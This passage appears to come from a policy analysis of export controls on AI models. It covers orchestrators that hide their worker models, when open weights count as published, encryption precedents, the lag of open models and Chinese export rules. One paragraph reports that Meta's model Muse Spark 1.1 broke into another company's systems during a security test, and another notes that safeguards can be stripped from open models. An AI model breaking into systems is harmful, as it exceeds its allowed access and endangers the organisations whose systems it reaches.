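The same lists show which models each customer could still use under a new control. If Commerce required a license for foreign access to all three closed models, the hospital would keep D and the subsidiary would keep D and E. The operator should test D on the hospital's actual work before this happens, to make sure it can handle necessary tasks such as reading medical records.

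The operator also has to pass these tests, because it is the developers' direct customer. If a Chinese group bought a majority of the Tokyo company, the company would lose A for all its customers, including the American ones. The operator may also face its own legal limits. In July 2026, Sakana did not offer Fugu in the European Union or the rest of the European Economic Area because it was still working to comply with privacy law and other European rules. So a French hospital couldn't use any of the pool's models through Fugu, even if it could buy some of them directly.

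### Who is responsible when the orchestrator hides its workers

Sakana AI's customers can see how many tokens each request used and what it cost, but not which models answered it. The company says on its product page that this information "is not exposed by design" because its choice and coordination of models are proprietary. This makes it harder to determine who is responsible for which export-control checks.

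A software firm in Vancouver might buy Fugu-Ultra through Vercel, a cloud company that resells access. Vercel's *Fugu Ultra* subjects use of the model to Sakana's terms. If Sakana buys Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's usual commercial terms, it has promised that its users are in countries Anthropic supports. Sakana may never learn where the Vancouver firm's users are, and the firm doesn't know when Anthropic's country list applies to those users. Sakana's only safe option is to pass on to every customer the strictest restrictions on any model Fugu-Ultra can call.

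Sakana is best placed to take responsibility, since it chooses the worker models and knows which one handled each step. Anthropic sees only requests from Sakana, and the Vancouver firm sees only the finished answer. But the others still have their own duties. If BIS put one of the Vancouver firm's clients on the Entity List, for example, the firm could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know which model had produced a controlled design.

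Export law also applies to a model's answers if they contain controlled technology. Suppose Anthropic sends such an answer from Opus 4.8 in Virginia to Sakana in Tokyo, and Sakana forwards it to a customer in Vietnam. The first transfer is an export and the second a reexport, so Anthropic and Sakana could each need a license. The final model might also assemble controlled information from three answers that were harmless individually. The developers of the models that produced those answers could not have detected this, because only the orchestrator had all three.

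Just Security's view that the company running a model is the exporter is hard to apply to an orchestrator, because Anthropic controls Opus's safeguards but Sakana decides who gets the answer. A regulator could reasonably hold each company responsible for the part it controls.

Sakana has a good commercial reason not to reveal which worker it chose for each answer, because a competitor could collect the choices and train its own router on them. But a customer usually needs only a list of the models in the pool and the countries where they run, notice before either changes, and a log that Sakana can produce if a regulator asks about a particular request. Sakana could provide all of this without revealing its routing method.

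Until it does, a customer with strict rules can use the faster Fugu and exclude the models it isn't allowed to use. The customer would have to exclude all but one model to know for certain which one answered, and would then have little reason to pay for an orchestrator.

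## Open release and the limits of controlling closed models

The EAR no longer apply to a model's weights once its developer publishes them, so an orchestrator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it whatever the Commerce Department decides. Open release also limits what the United States can achieve by controlling closed models, because a foreign customer who loses access to one can download an open model instead. In mid-2026, most estimates put the best open models three to eight months behind the best closed ones.

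### When weights count as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes unclassified technology and software once someone has made them available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The exclusion covers both, so it doesn't matter whether model weights count as technology or software. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the text in force on 13 August 2026, and Morrison Foerster lists no change to this section in the November 2026 rule.

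A developer can charge for the weights and still publish them, because the section covers subscriptions that anyone may buy. But if a developer sends its weights to every researcher who applies and forbids them to pass on copies, the weights remain unpublished, even if ten thousand people have them. A license that lets anyone copy the weights but prohibits military use is a less clear case, though the weights probably count as published because the license restricts use rather than dissemination. If the license forbids sending copies to China, it restricts dissemination directly, and a careful developer wouldn't rely on the exclusion.

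BIS has made two exceptions that keep published files under the EAR. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets certain conditions, such as the public availability of its source code. A file posted online also stays under the EAR if it is ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun's frame or receiver. The gun exception is more relevant to AI because model weights are also a file that a machine can use directly. BIS could try to add a third exception by rule to keep published weights under the EAR.

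### What remains controlled

The ordinary export rules apply until a model is released. If a developer plans to publish a model in March but sends a copy to an Irish hosting company in February to prepare for the launch, it has exported the model. Such an export has probably not needed a license since BIS took weights off the control list in November 2026, but the developer still has to check who the recipient is.

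Section 734.7 also excludes some material before publication. An author may send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to foreign reviewers or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once accepted. A developer could perhaps rely on this to let a foreign university study a model before release. It would not apply to the Irish hosting company, because that company isn't reviewing the model.

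Publishing a model's weights does not publish the training code, the training data, a stronger version that the developer keeps for itself or a private fine-tune. If a Boston startup trains a published model further on medical records and keeps the new weights private, those weights are subject to the EAR. A Tokyo startup that does the same work in Japan is probably outside the EAR, because the published weights it started from do not count as controlled American content.

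### The encryption cases

The government has tried to license the publication of computer files before. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He asked the State Department for permission to share the source code and an academic paper describing the algorithm. The department refused to allow either, and Bernstein sued.

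Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the district court held that Bernstein's paper and source code were speech, and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it stopped speech before it happened. The court also suggested that object code was protected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein but limited its reasoning to source code, which cryptographers use to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations.

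The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of its judges could rehear the case. According to Rozenshtein, the government settled before the panel ruled and let Bernstein post his work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

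Like the encryption controls, a license requirement for open weights would make people in the United States get official permission before putting a file online for anyone to read or copy.

The analogy is weaker for the weights file itself. A programmer can read source code and learn how an algorithm works, but not even an expert can understand a model by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein concludes that weights are mainly instructions for a machine and that distributing them is not generally protected speech. He answers the objection that weights teach people about the model by citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

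Another difference also favors the government. Anyone who understood Snuffle could have recreated the program, so the control on its source code suppressed the idea too. A control on weights would leave the developer free to publish its research papers and training methods, because someone who knows how a model works must still pay to train it.

A Lawfare article disputes that weights fall outside the First Amendment, arguing that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. This argument seems too broad, since a file does not communicate anything to a reader just because its maker used books to produce it. Rozenshtein concedes a better argument, based on users' rights. The government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because players can't read its object code, and people may have a similar right to run a model.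 He answered in 2024 that most users don't need the weights, because they can use models in the cloud. That answer became less convincing in June 2026, when the government restricted cloud access as well.

The procedure could be unconstitutional even if weights are not speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider weights probably unprotected but would still class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the status of weights unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Courts reviewing licenses for speech usually look for clear criteria and prompt judicial review, and the June letter to Anthropic provided neither.

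### Could a letter stop an open release?

If an American developer announced on Friday that it would publish a model's weights on Monday, BIS could send it an is-informed letter over the weekend. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that BIS's power over military intelligence risks covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS could act even though the weights are not on the control list.

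BIS would have a stronger factual case against a developer that posts weights on a public website than it had against Anthropic, because a Chinese intelligence officer could simply download the weights, while a company that hosts a model can at least try to keep him out.

The developer could reply that the EAR exclude publication. Under an older set of official answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a scientist needs no license to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the EAR do not cover technology "that is made public by the transaction in question". On that reasoning, BIS cannot require a license for the upload, because the upload itself takes the weights outside the EAR. The supplement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2011, but the present section 734.7, which dates from 2016, does not repeat the sentence. It refers to software that someone "has" made available,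 so BIS could argue that the weights are still subject to the EAR at the moment of upload.

The developer's reading makes more sense of the exclusion, which would mean little if BIS could forbid the publication that satisfies it. But the developer would probably wait anyway, because it would face criminal penalties if it published and then lost in court. A lawsuit could take months, so a letter from BIS could delay an open release even if a court later found the letter unlawful. There seems to be no public example of BIS trying this.

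The government would also have much less time to act than in June, when Anthropic could still turn Fable 5 off. If BIS sent a letter three days after an open release, the weights would already be outside the EAR and on computers around the world. To act in time, the government has to know about a release in advance and have tested the model, or at least have some idea of what it can do.

A letter to an American developer would also do nothing about a laboratory in Beijing that trains and publishes a comparable model.

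### What a government can do after release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall a model's weights after an open release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

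MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, is more hopeful about restricting open models after release. He proposes banning those that fail a safety assessment. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud such as Amazon's, and both are subject to US law. He compares the ban to gun control, which can be worthwhile even though some criminals keep their guns.

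This would be a domestic ban, not an export control, and it would work best against ordinary companies. It would not do much against a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one copy and its own hardware. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. With 757 H100s, just under the threshold of the November 2026 data-center rule, a company could run 94 copies. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but they are a poor way to stop anyone from running one that is already public.

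### US policy and the developers' positions

As of November 2026, no published US export rule specifically restricts the release of model weights, and the government has apparently also left open models out of its voluntary safety reviews. On 4 August, the White House told leading AI companies that it would not test Chinese open-weight models under the new safety framework, according to unnamed sources cited in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) reports that American open models are also exempt. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question of which models the framework covers as unresolved.

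Despite the exemption, the administration has no settled policy of supporting open-weight models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI. But Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's list of 15 critical technologies, published that month, does not include open-weight AI. Some officials had considered restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" and said that sanctions were "on the table". His concern was Chinese models, which raise separate legal problems for the companies that use them.

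Companies that sell chips or release weights mostly oppose restrictions. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models help AI develop and make it more secure. Nvidia gains from wide use of free models because it sells chips to those who run them.

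Anthropic keeps its weights private and wants the government to test both open and closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory safety reviews of both, and The Straits Times describes the exemption as a setback for him. OpenAI has released some open-weight models but concentrates on closed ones. Dean Ball of OpenAI has argued that free models could remove the incentive to invest in better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he can't claim both that frontier models are valuable and that customers will abandon them for free ones, since people will pay for the best models if they are worth the price.

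Customers might value the most capable models and still not pay enough to cover the cost of developing them, if they can get much the same abilities for free by waiting a few months. Whether this is happening is an empirical question that depends on how far the free models lag behind.

MacCarthy objects that the exemption is inconsistent. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta said it would publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. It would be strange if the decision to publish removed the reason to test, especially since only a test before release could still change the outcome. The government could test the model with its safeguards already removed, which would show what it can do for the people most likely to misuse it. That would address the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can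 strip out its safeguards, sometimes in minutes.

### How far behind the open models are

Most estimates express the gap as a lag:

lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first reached the same score

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) compared open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. On 17 June 2026, the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with a score of 51. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but this lag doesn't predict how long an open model would take to match Fable 5, which had already scored 60.

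Epoch AI found that open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models well over four months apart, in August 2025 and spring 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly, although a change of one month could easily be noise.

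CAISI estimated a longer lag than Epoch AI did. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI compared the best American models with the best Chinese ones on its own set of benchmarks, while Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, regardless of country.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, sometimes without meaning to. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four months would give CAISI's eight, but this may be a coincidence. Private tests can also overstate the gap, according to the same analysis. People who run them often use outside companies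 to host Chinese models so that the questions stay secret, and bad hosting makes a model look worse than it is.

In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review. But Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about four months apart, so the six months may be counted to the date of the evaluation. If so, CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 is much closer to Epoch AI's average than it seems.

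The lag also varies with the task. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of whether a model can follow furniture assembly from photographs. But on 16 July an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, took first place on one major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 37 days earlier.

Cyber ability is the most relevant measure for the June order. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That range leaves a lot of room for disagreement about policy, and rankings on general tests can't narrow it, because developers may train some models more heavily on code than others. All these figures predate the autumn of 2026, when developers released stronger open and closed models.

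### What usage shares show

Customers are using the alternatives. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Chinese open-weight models' share of token usage among the top models on OpenRouter rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent in 2026. The original source is presumably OpenRouter's own usage data. National Law Review instead describes the figure as a share of all tokens and refers to Chinese models generally. The narrower description is safer, because a share among the top models excludes usage of lower-ranked models.

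The figure is a poor measure of the AI market as a whole. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude do so through the developers' own apps, and large companies usually buy from the developer or a cloud provider. OpenRouter's data includes none of this use. It also misses much of the use of open models, because it doesn't cover companies that download a model and run it themselves.

Tokens also differ in price. If Chinese models cost $1 per million tokens and the others $10, a 61 percent share of tokens would be only about 14 percent of spending:

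61 × $1 ÷ (61 × $1 + 39 × $10) ≈ 0.14

Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and that about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on them. An automated system may download the same model every time it restarts, so a billion downloads could represent far fewer users. The share of derivative models is more informative, because somebody had to choose Qwen and build on it, but many derivative models are experiments that nobody uses.

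### Do controls only move customers to open models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order pushed customers toward Chinese and open models, and that two releases that soon followed were not a coincidence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen.

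The advertising may well have been a response, but the models can't have been, because nobody can train and test a large model overnight. The timing of the usage figures also weakens the argument. Chinese models had been gaining usage on OpenRouter since late 2024, long before the US government restricted any hosted model, and their low prices could explain much of the increase. The United Arab Emirates built its reasoning model K2 Think on Qwen in 2025.

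Showing that the order moved customers to open models would require following the same customers over time. For example, a marketplace could compare foreign accounts that used Anthropic's models before 12 June with foreign accounts that used Google's, and check which group sent a larger share of its requests to open models afterwards. It could also check how many customers returned to Anthropic after 1 July. If most returned within weeks, the order caused an interruption but not a lasting shift. Even a lasting shift away from Anthropic wouldn't show that customers moved to open models, because they might have gone to OpenAI. The order also left Opus 4.8 available, which was a much easier replacement for Fable 5 than a new model on rented servers.

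A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on June. Just Security warns that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, it would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world toward Chinese open models. Many governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a frontier model or depend on an expensive closed one, so they will build on whatever open models are available. This is a good reason not to stop American open releases, but a weaker objection to controls on closed models, since these users weren't going to buy the most expensive closed models anyway.

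### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

The opposite view is that even a short delay is valuable. If for four months only vetted defenders have a model that finds software vulnerabilities, they can use that time to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities.

A control produces that time only if the closed model can do something that open models can't. In its June comparison, Anthropic found no such lead over Kimi K2.7 on the tasks from Amazon's report. To find out whether Fable 5 had a lead on harder attacks, someone would have to test both models with their safeguards removed.

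The value of a delay also depends on what defenders do with the time. The best evidence would be a count of the serious flaws that organizations such as the members of Project Glasswing found with a restricted model and fixed before any open model could find them. If companies take six months to install a fix, a four-month lead helps them much less than it seems to.

The value of a few months' lead also depends on the user. A firm that translates contracts can manage with a model from last winter, so if it loses access to a closed model, it will probably switch and lose little. An intelligence service looking for an unknown flaw in a power company's software may gain a great deal from having the best model first. Restricting only the dangerous abilities, as Anthropic's classifiers try to do, would spare the translation firm, but this works only while the developer controls the model. Once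 an open model has the same abilities, the restriction mainly inconveniences the closed model's customers. The government would need to notice when that happens, and CAISI could help by repeating its cyber tests whenever a strong open model appears.

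## Building on Chinese models under American and Chinese rules

The Commerce Department can't cut off access to a Chinese model by sending its developer a letter, which is one reason companies build on Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM. But American export controls limit what these companies may send to the Chinese developer, and China has begun to control what its developers send abroad. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese exporters have had to register exports of certain AI technologies, and China's government has also proposed a license requirement.

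The effect of these rules depends on whether a company calls the developer's API, runs downloaded weights itself, or works with the developer to improve the model.

### Calling the developer's API

The EAR restrict what users send to a Chinese company, not the answers they receive, so the main legal risk is in the prompt. If a programmer in Ohio pastes her employer's unpublished source code into a chatbot that runs in Beijing, she exports the code to China. Ordinary commercial code is usually EAR99 and needs no license unless the recipient or its intended use is restricted.

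The answer changes if the developer is on the Entity List. BIS added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, on the grounds that its AI research helped modernize China's military. The listing requires a license to send the company any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. The Ohio programmer could break the law by pasting the same code into Z.ai's API. A published press release is not subject to the EAR, so the listing does not restrict her from pasting that in. She may also pay Z.ai for the service, because the Entity List does not restrict payments. Treasury's blocking sanctions, by contrast, generally prohibit Americans from any dealings with a sanctioned company.

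Who runs the model also matters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Z.ai offers its models on American clouds such as Amazon Web Services. If Amazon runs a model on its own servers in Virginia and doesn't pass the prompts on, the programmer's code goes to Amazon, not Z.ai.

A customer may not know that it is dealing with a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies in which listed firms own at least 50 percent. It then suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (GMT8Press, *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters*, 2025). Unless BIS extended the suspension, a Singapore subsidiary that sells its listed parent's API is now under the same restrictions as the parent.

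Other Chinese developers could face similar restrictions. American officials have threatened investigations and sanctions over distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has condemned these threats as stigmatizing Chinese companies on fabricated grounds. The threats have not become rules, but a company that depends on a Chinese API should know what data it sends there so that it can stop sending it quickly if BIS lists the developer.

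### Huawei chips and banned apps

A Chinese API may run on Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 guidance, BIS warned that these chips were probably designed or made with American technology and without the required licenses. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids buying, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS therefore says that a company using an Ascend chip risks violating the EAR, even outside China. BIS was interpreting an existing prohibition, so the risk doesn't depend on a new rule.

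A company that rents an Ascend server and installs a model on it is clearly using the chip. It is less clear whether a customer uses the chip by sending a question to an API, since the customer doesn't choose the hardware and may not know what it is. The problem could become more common. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it so that they would buy Chinese chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. A cautious customer can ask the developer which chips it uses, or get the same open model from a host that uses Nvidia's. The guidance concerns the chips, not models trained on them.

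Some governments have restricted particular Chinese apps. In early 2025, Texas and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. These measures had different purposes, so a supplier has to read each one. A ban that names only an app wouldn't affect DeepSeek's weights on a supplier's own server, but Australia's also covered DeepSeek "products", so it's less clear whether it applies to the weights. A company that sells software to a government also has to check its contract, which may exclude Chinese models even where no law does.

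### Running downloaded weights

A company that runs the weights itself avoids most of these problems. Its prompts stay on its own servers, so it exports nothing to the developer. The weights are already published and therefore outside the EAR. If BIS later adds the developer to the Entity List, the company can keep using its copy, because the list restricts dealings with the developer, not the use of files it has already published.

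The company still has to follow the model's license. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the license notice. Other developers may impose more conditions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that open weights don't necessarily come with an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute them.

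The hardware rules still apply. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips has the problem described above, and one that serves Chinese-owned customers from a large foreign data center may come under BIS's November 2026 rule.

### Fine-tuning a model and sharing the results

Suppose a company in Boston fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on its repair manuals. It exports nothing as long as it keeps the new weights in Boston and shows them to no foreign person. If it privately sends the weights to Z.ai, it probably needs a license, because the weights are subject to the EAR and Z.ai is on the Entity List. The same goes for unpublished training code. The license requirement could also apply to a video call in which an engineer at the company explains to Z.ai how she fixed a fault in the training process.

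The EAR no longer apply if the company posts the weights and an explanation of its method on a public website, where Z.ai can download them like anyone else. This is odd, because Z.ai gets the same help either way.

Technical support can also cause problems. A Z.ai engineer who logs in to the Boston server to fix a fault can look at the published weights freely, but may also see the company's own source code.

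A firm in Munich has more freedom. If it fine-tunes the model in Germany with its own data and code, the result is probably outside the EAR, so it can send the weights to Z.ai. But if it trains a model for Z.ai on rented American chips, the data center may need a license under the November 2026 rule, just as if Z.ai had rented the chips directly.

### What China already requires

China controls technology exports through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a license to export restricted ones. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that MOFCOM has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. In 2020, MOFCOM added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets. The July 2025 revision, translated into English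 in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

The official notice of the catalogue's 2025 revision, 商务部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), places technologies with both civilian and military uses under China's separate dual-use controls. Those controls matter to companies that put models into machines because, from 29 December 2026, they will require licenses for some robots and for software used to train AI models for walking robots, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026).

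On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, counts 23 AI technologies among them, of which six would be prohibited and 17 restricted. The public could comment until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal, so the new license requirements were not in force then.

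But the announcement also created a registration duty that took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue is in force. Exporters have to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three triggers: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing technology in China for use abroad, and putting it under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add others. Exports begun but not completed by 16 October also need registration.

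Registration has not stopped open releases so far. On 22 October, an account run by China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration therefore delayed them by six days at most. State media had an interest in presenting the process as easy, though. DeepSeek and MiniMax are also leading companies, and a small developer may have to wait longer.

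The duty can also affect foreign companies with staff in China. If a French company's Shanghai laboratory fine-tunes a very large Chinese model and sends the new weights to Paris without publishing them, it may be exporting a listed technology, even though the public can already download the original model.

### Which models would need a Chinese license

The most important proposed entry for model developers would cover the weights, source code, architecture and certain other core technology of large models. It would apply to a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

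The first number is the same as in the American weights rule, but it currently matters less in China. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test covers models that this one misses. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active if its name follows the usual convention. With the formula for training compute, it would need

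10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

to reach the first threshold, but it is already over the second. ChinaTalk lists three more Chinese models over 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen 3.8 Max. More will follow, since Alibaba announced in September that it plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

The ranking test is much vaguer. The draft lists overall performance, specialized abilities, usage, safety and training efficiency, but doesn't specify whose rankings count. GLM-5.2 has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, yet CAISI judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out, according to National Law Review. So it might have needed a license in June but not a few months later, once ten better models had appeared.

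A separate entry restricts models that are offered as services and were trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times combines this entry with the 2-trillion-parameter test, but the law firms treat the two as independent. The draft exempts important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. It also exempts models with no more than 0.1 percent important data if they meet further conditions, such as not reproducing that data in their answers. If the share is measured in tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be prohibited. Foreign customers have no practical way to check any of this, so they would have to rely on the developer's word.

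### How delivery changes the Chinese rules

MOFCOM has answered the question that the June letter to Anthropic left open in the United States. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's official answers. They make the test whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so the same model gets different treatment depending on how the developer delivers it:

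| Delivery of a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app or online software | No license |
| Reduced version on the user's own device | No license |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | License, which can be automatic |
| Private copy of the weights for a foreign customer | License |
| Open release | License, which can be automatic |
| Weights that are already public | No license |

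MOFCOM says automatic licensing will essentially let companies export as soon as they file. The Chinese proposal is also clearer than US rules about open releases. Publishing the weights counts as an export that needs an automatic license, and the weights are free of controls afterwards.

The exemption for APIs refers to restricted models, so it doesn't clearly protect a service that uses a prohibited one. MOFCOM also hasn't defined what counts as a reduced version for devices, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the label "on-device model". A phone maker that installs a small, compressed Qwen should be fine, but a hospital that installs almost the full model on a large local machine may not be.

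The proposal in its present form is favorable to open release. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a MOFCOM spokesperson presents automatic licensing as a way to support open-source AI. But models would still need a license, so MOFCOM could later hold back a particular model by removing it from automatic licensing, without writing a new system of controls. Developers therefore have a reason to publish their largest models before the catalogue becomes final.

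### Foreign purchases of Chinese AI companies

China can also stop a foreign company from buying the developer. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, the National Development and Reform Commission led a security review, and the companies had to reverse the purchase, according to ChinaTalk.

The registration rule now covers deals that give a foreign party ownership or control of listed technology in China. ChinaTalk expects the final catalogue to require an export license for a deal like Meta's, even if the startup has moved its headquarters abroad. For now, registration only informs MOFCOM, and the government would have to use its other powers to block a sale. A company that builds a product on a Chinese startup's technology therefore can't assume it could buy the startup to secure its supply.

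China also requires any AI product offered to the public there to pass a security assessment and be filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The requirement applies to a foreign company that sells its product in China, but not to one that only uses a Chinese model elsewhere.

### National models with foreign bases

Many countries that want their own AI have built on someone else's model. The UAE built K2 Think on Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION models, which specialize in Southeast Asian languages, to a Qwen3 base. More than a third of the national projects that build on open models use American ones. American companies have also built on Chinese models. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship.

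National Law Review argues that a national model inherits its base model's legal exposure, but this is true of only some risks. Suppose a bank in Jakarta uses a chatbot that a local firm built on Singapore's SEA-LION, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen3. If BIS put Alibaba on the Entity List, the chatbot would still work. Neither the bank nor the firm would need a license to run it, because they send Alibaba nothing. SEA-LION's developers would have to be careful about sending American technology to Alibaba, but they could keep improving the Qwen3 weights they already have.

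Other risks do pass from a base model to the models and products built on it. Its license can bind everyone who builds on it, and a government contract that excludes Chinese models may exclude SEA-LION too. If Beijing held back the next Qwen, Singapore would have to stay with an aging base or repeat its work on another one. Singapore's move to Qwen3 shows that changing bases is possible, but the firms that build on SEA-LION would then have to adapt and test their products again.

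A foreign base can also defeat the political purpose of a national model. South Korea reportedly cut Naver, the country's largest search company, from its national model program because Naver had relied on pretrained components that weren't its own. The dispute concerned a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder converts images into numbers a language model can use. The government was paying for a model that Koreans could build from scratch, and a borrowed encoder didn't demonstrate that ability, even though Alibaba couldn't have switched it off.

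### A European firm's choice

An insurer in Lyon whose customers are all European might want a model to read claims. It could use an American hosted model or a Chinese one, or it could download Chinese weights and run them on its own Nvidia servers in France.

| | American hosted model | Chinese hosted model | Chinese weights in Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington could do | Require a license for foreign use | List or sanction the developer | Restrict the sale of more chips |
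| How soon it would hurt | The same day | Data limits at once; payments could fail under sanctions | When the insurer needs new hardware |
| What Beijing could do | Nothing directly | Order the developer to stop the service | Hold back the next version |
| How soon it would hurt | Not applicable | Possibly the same day | Months later, as the model ages |

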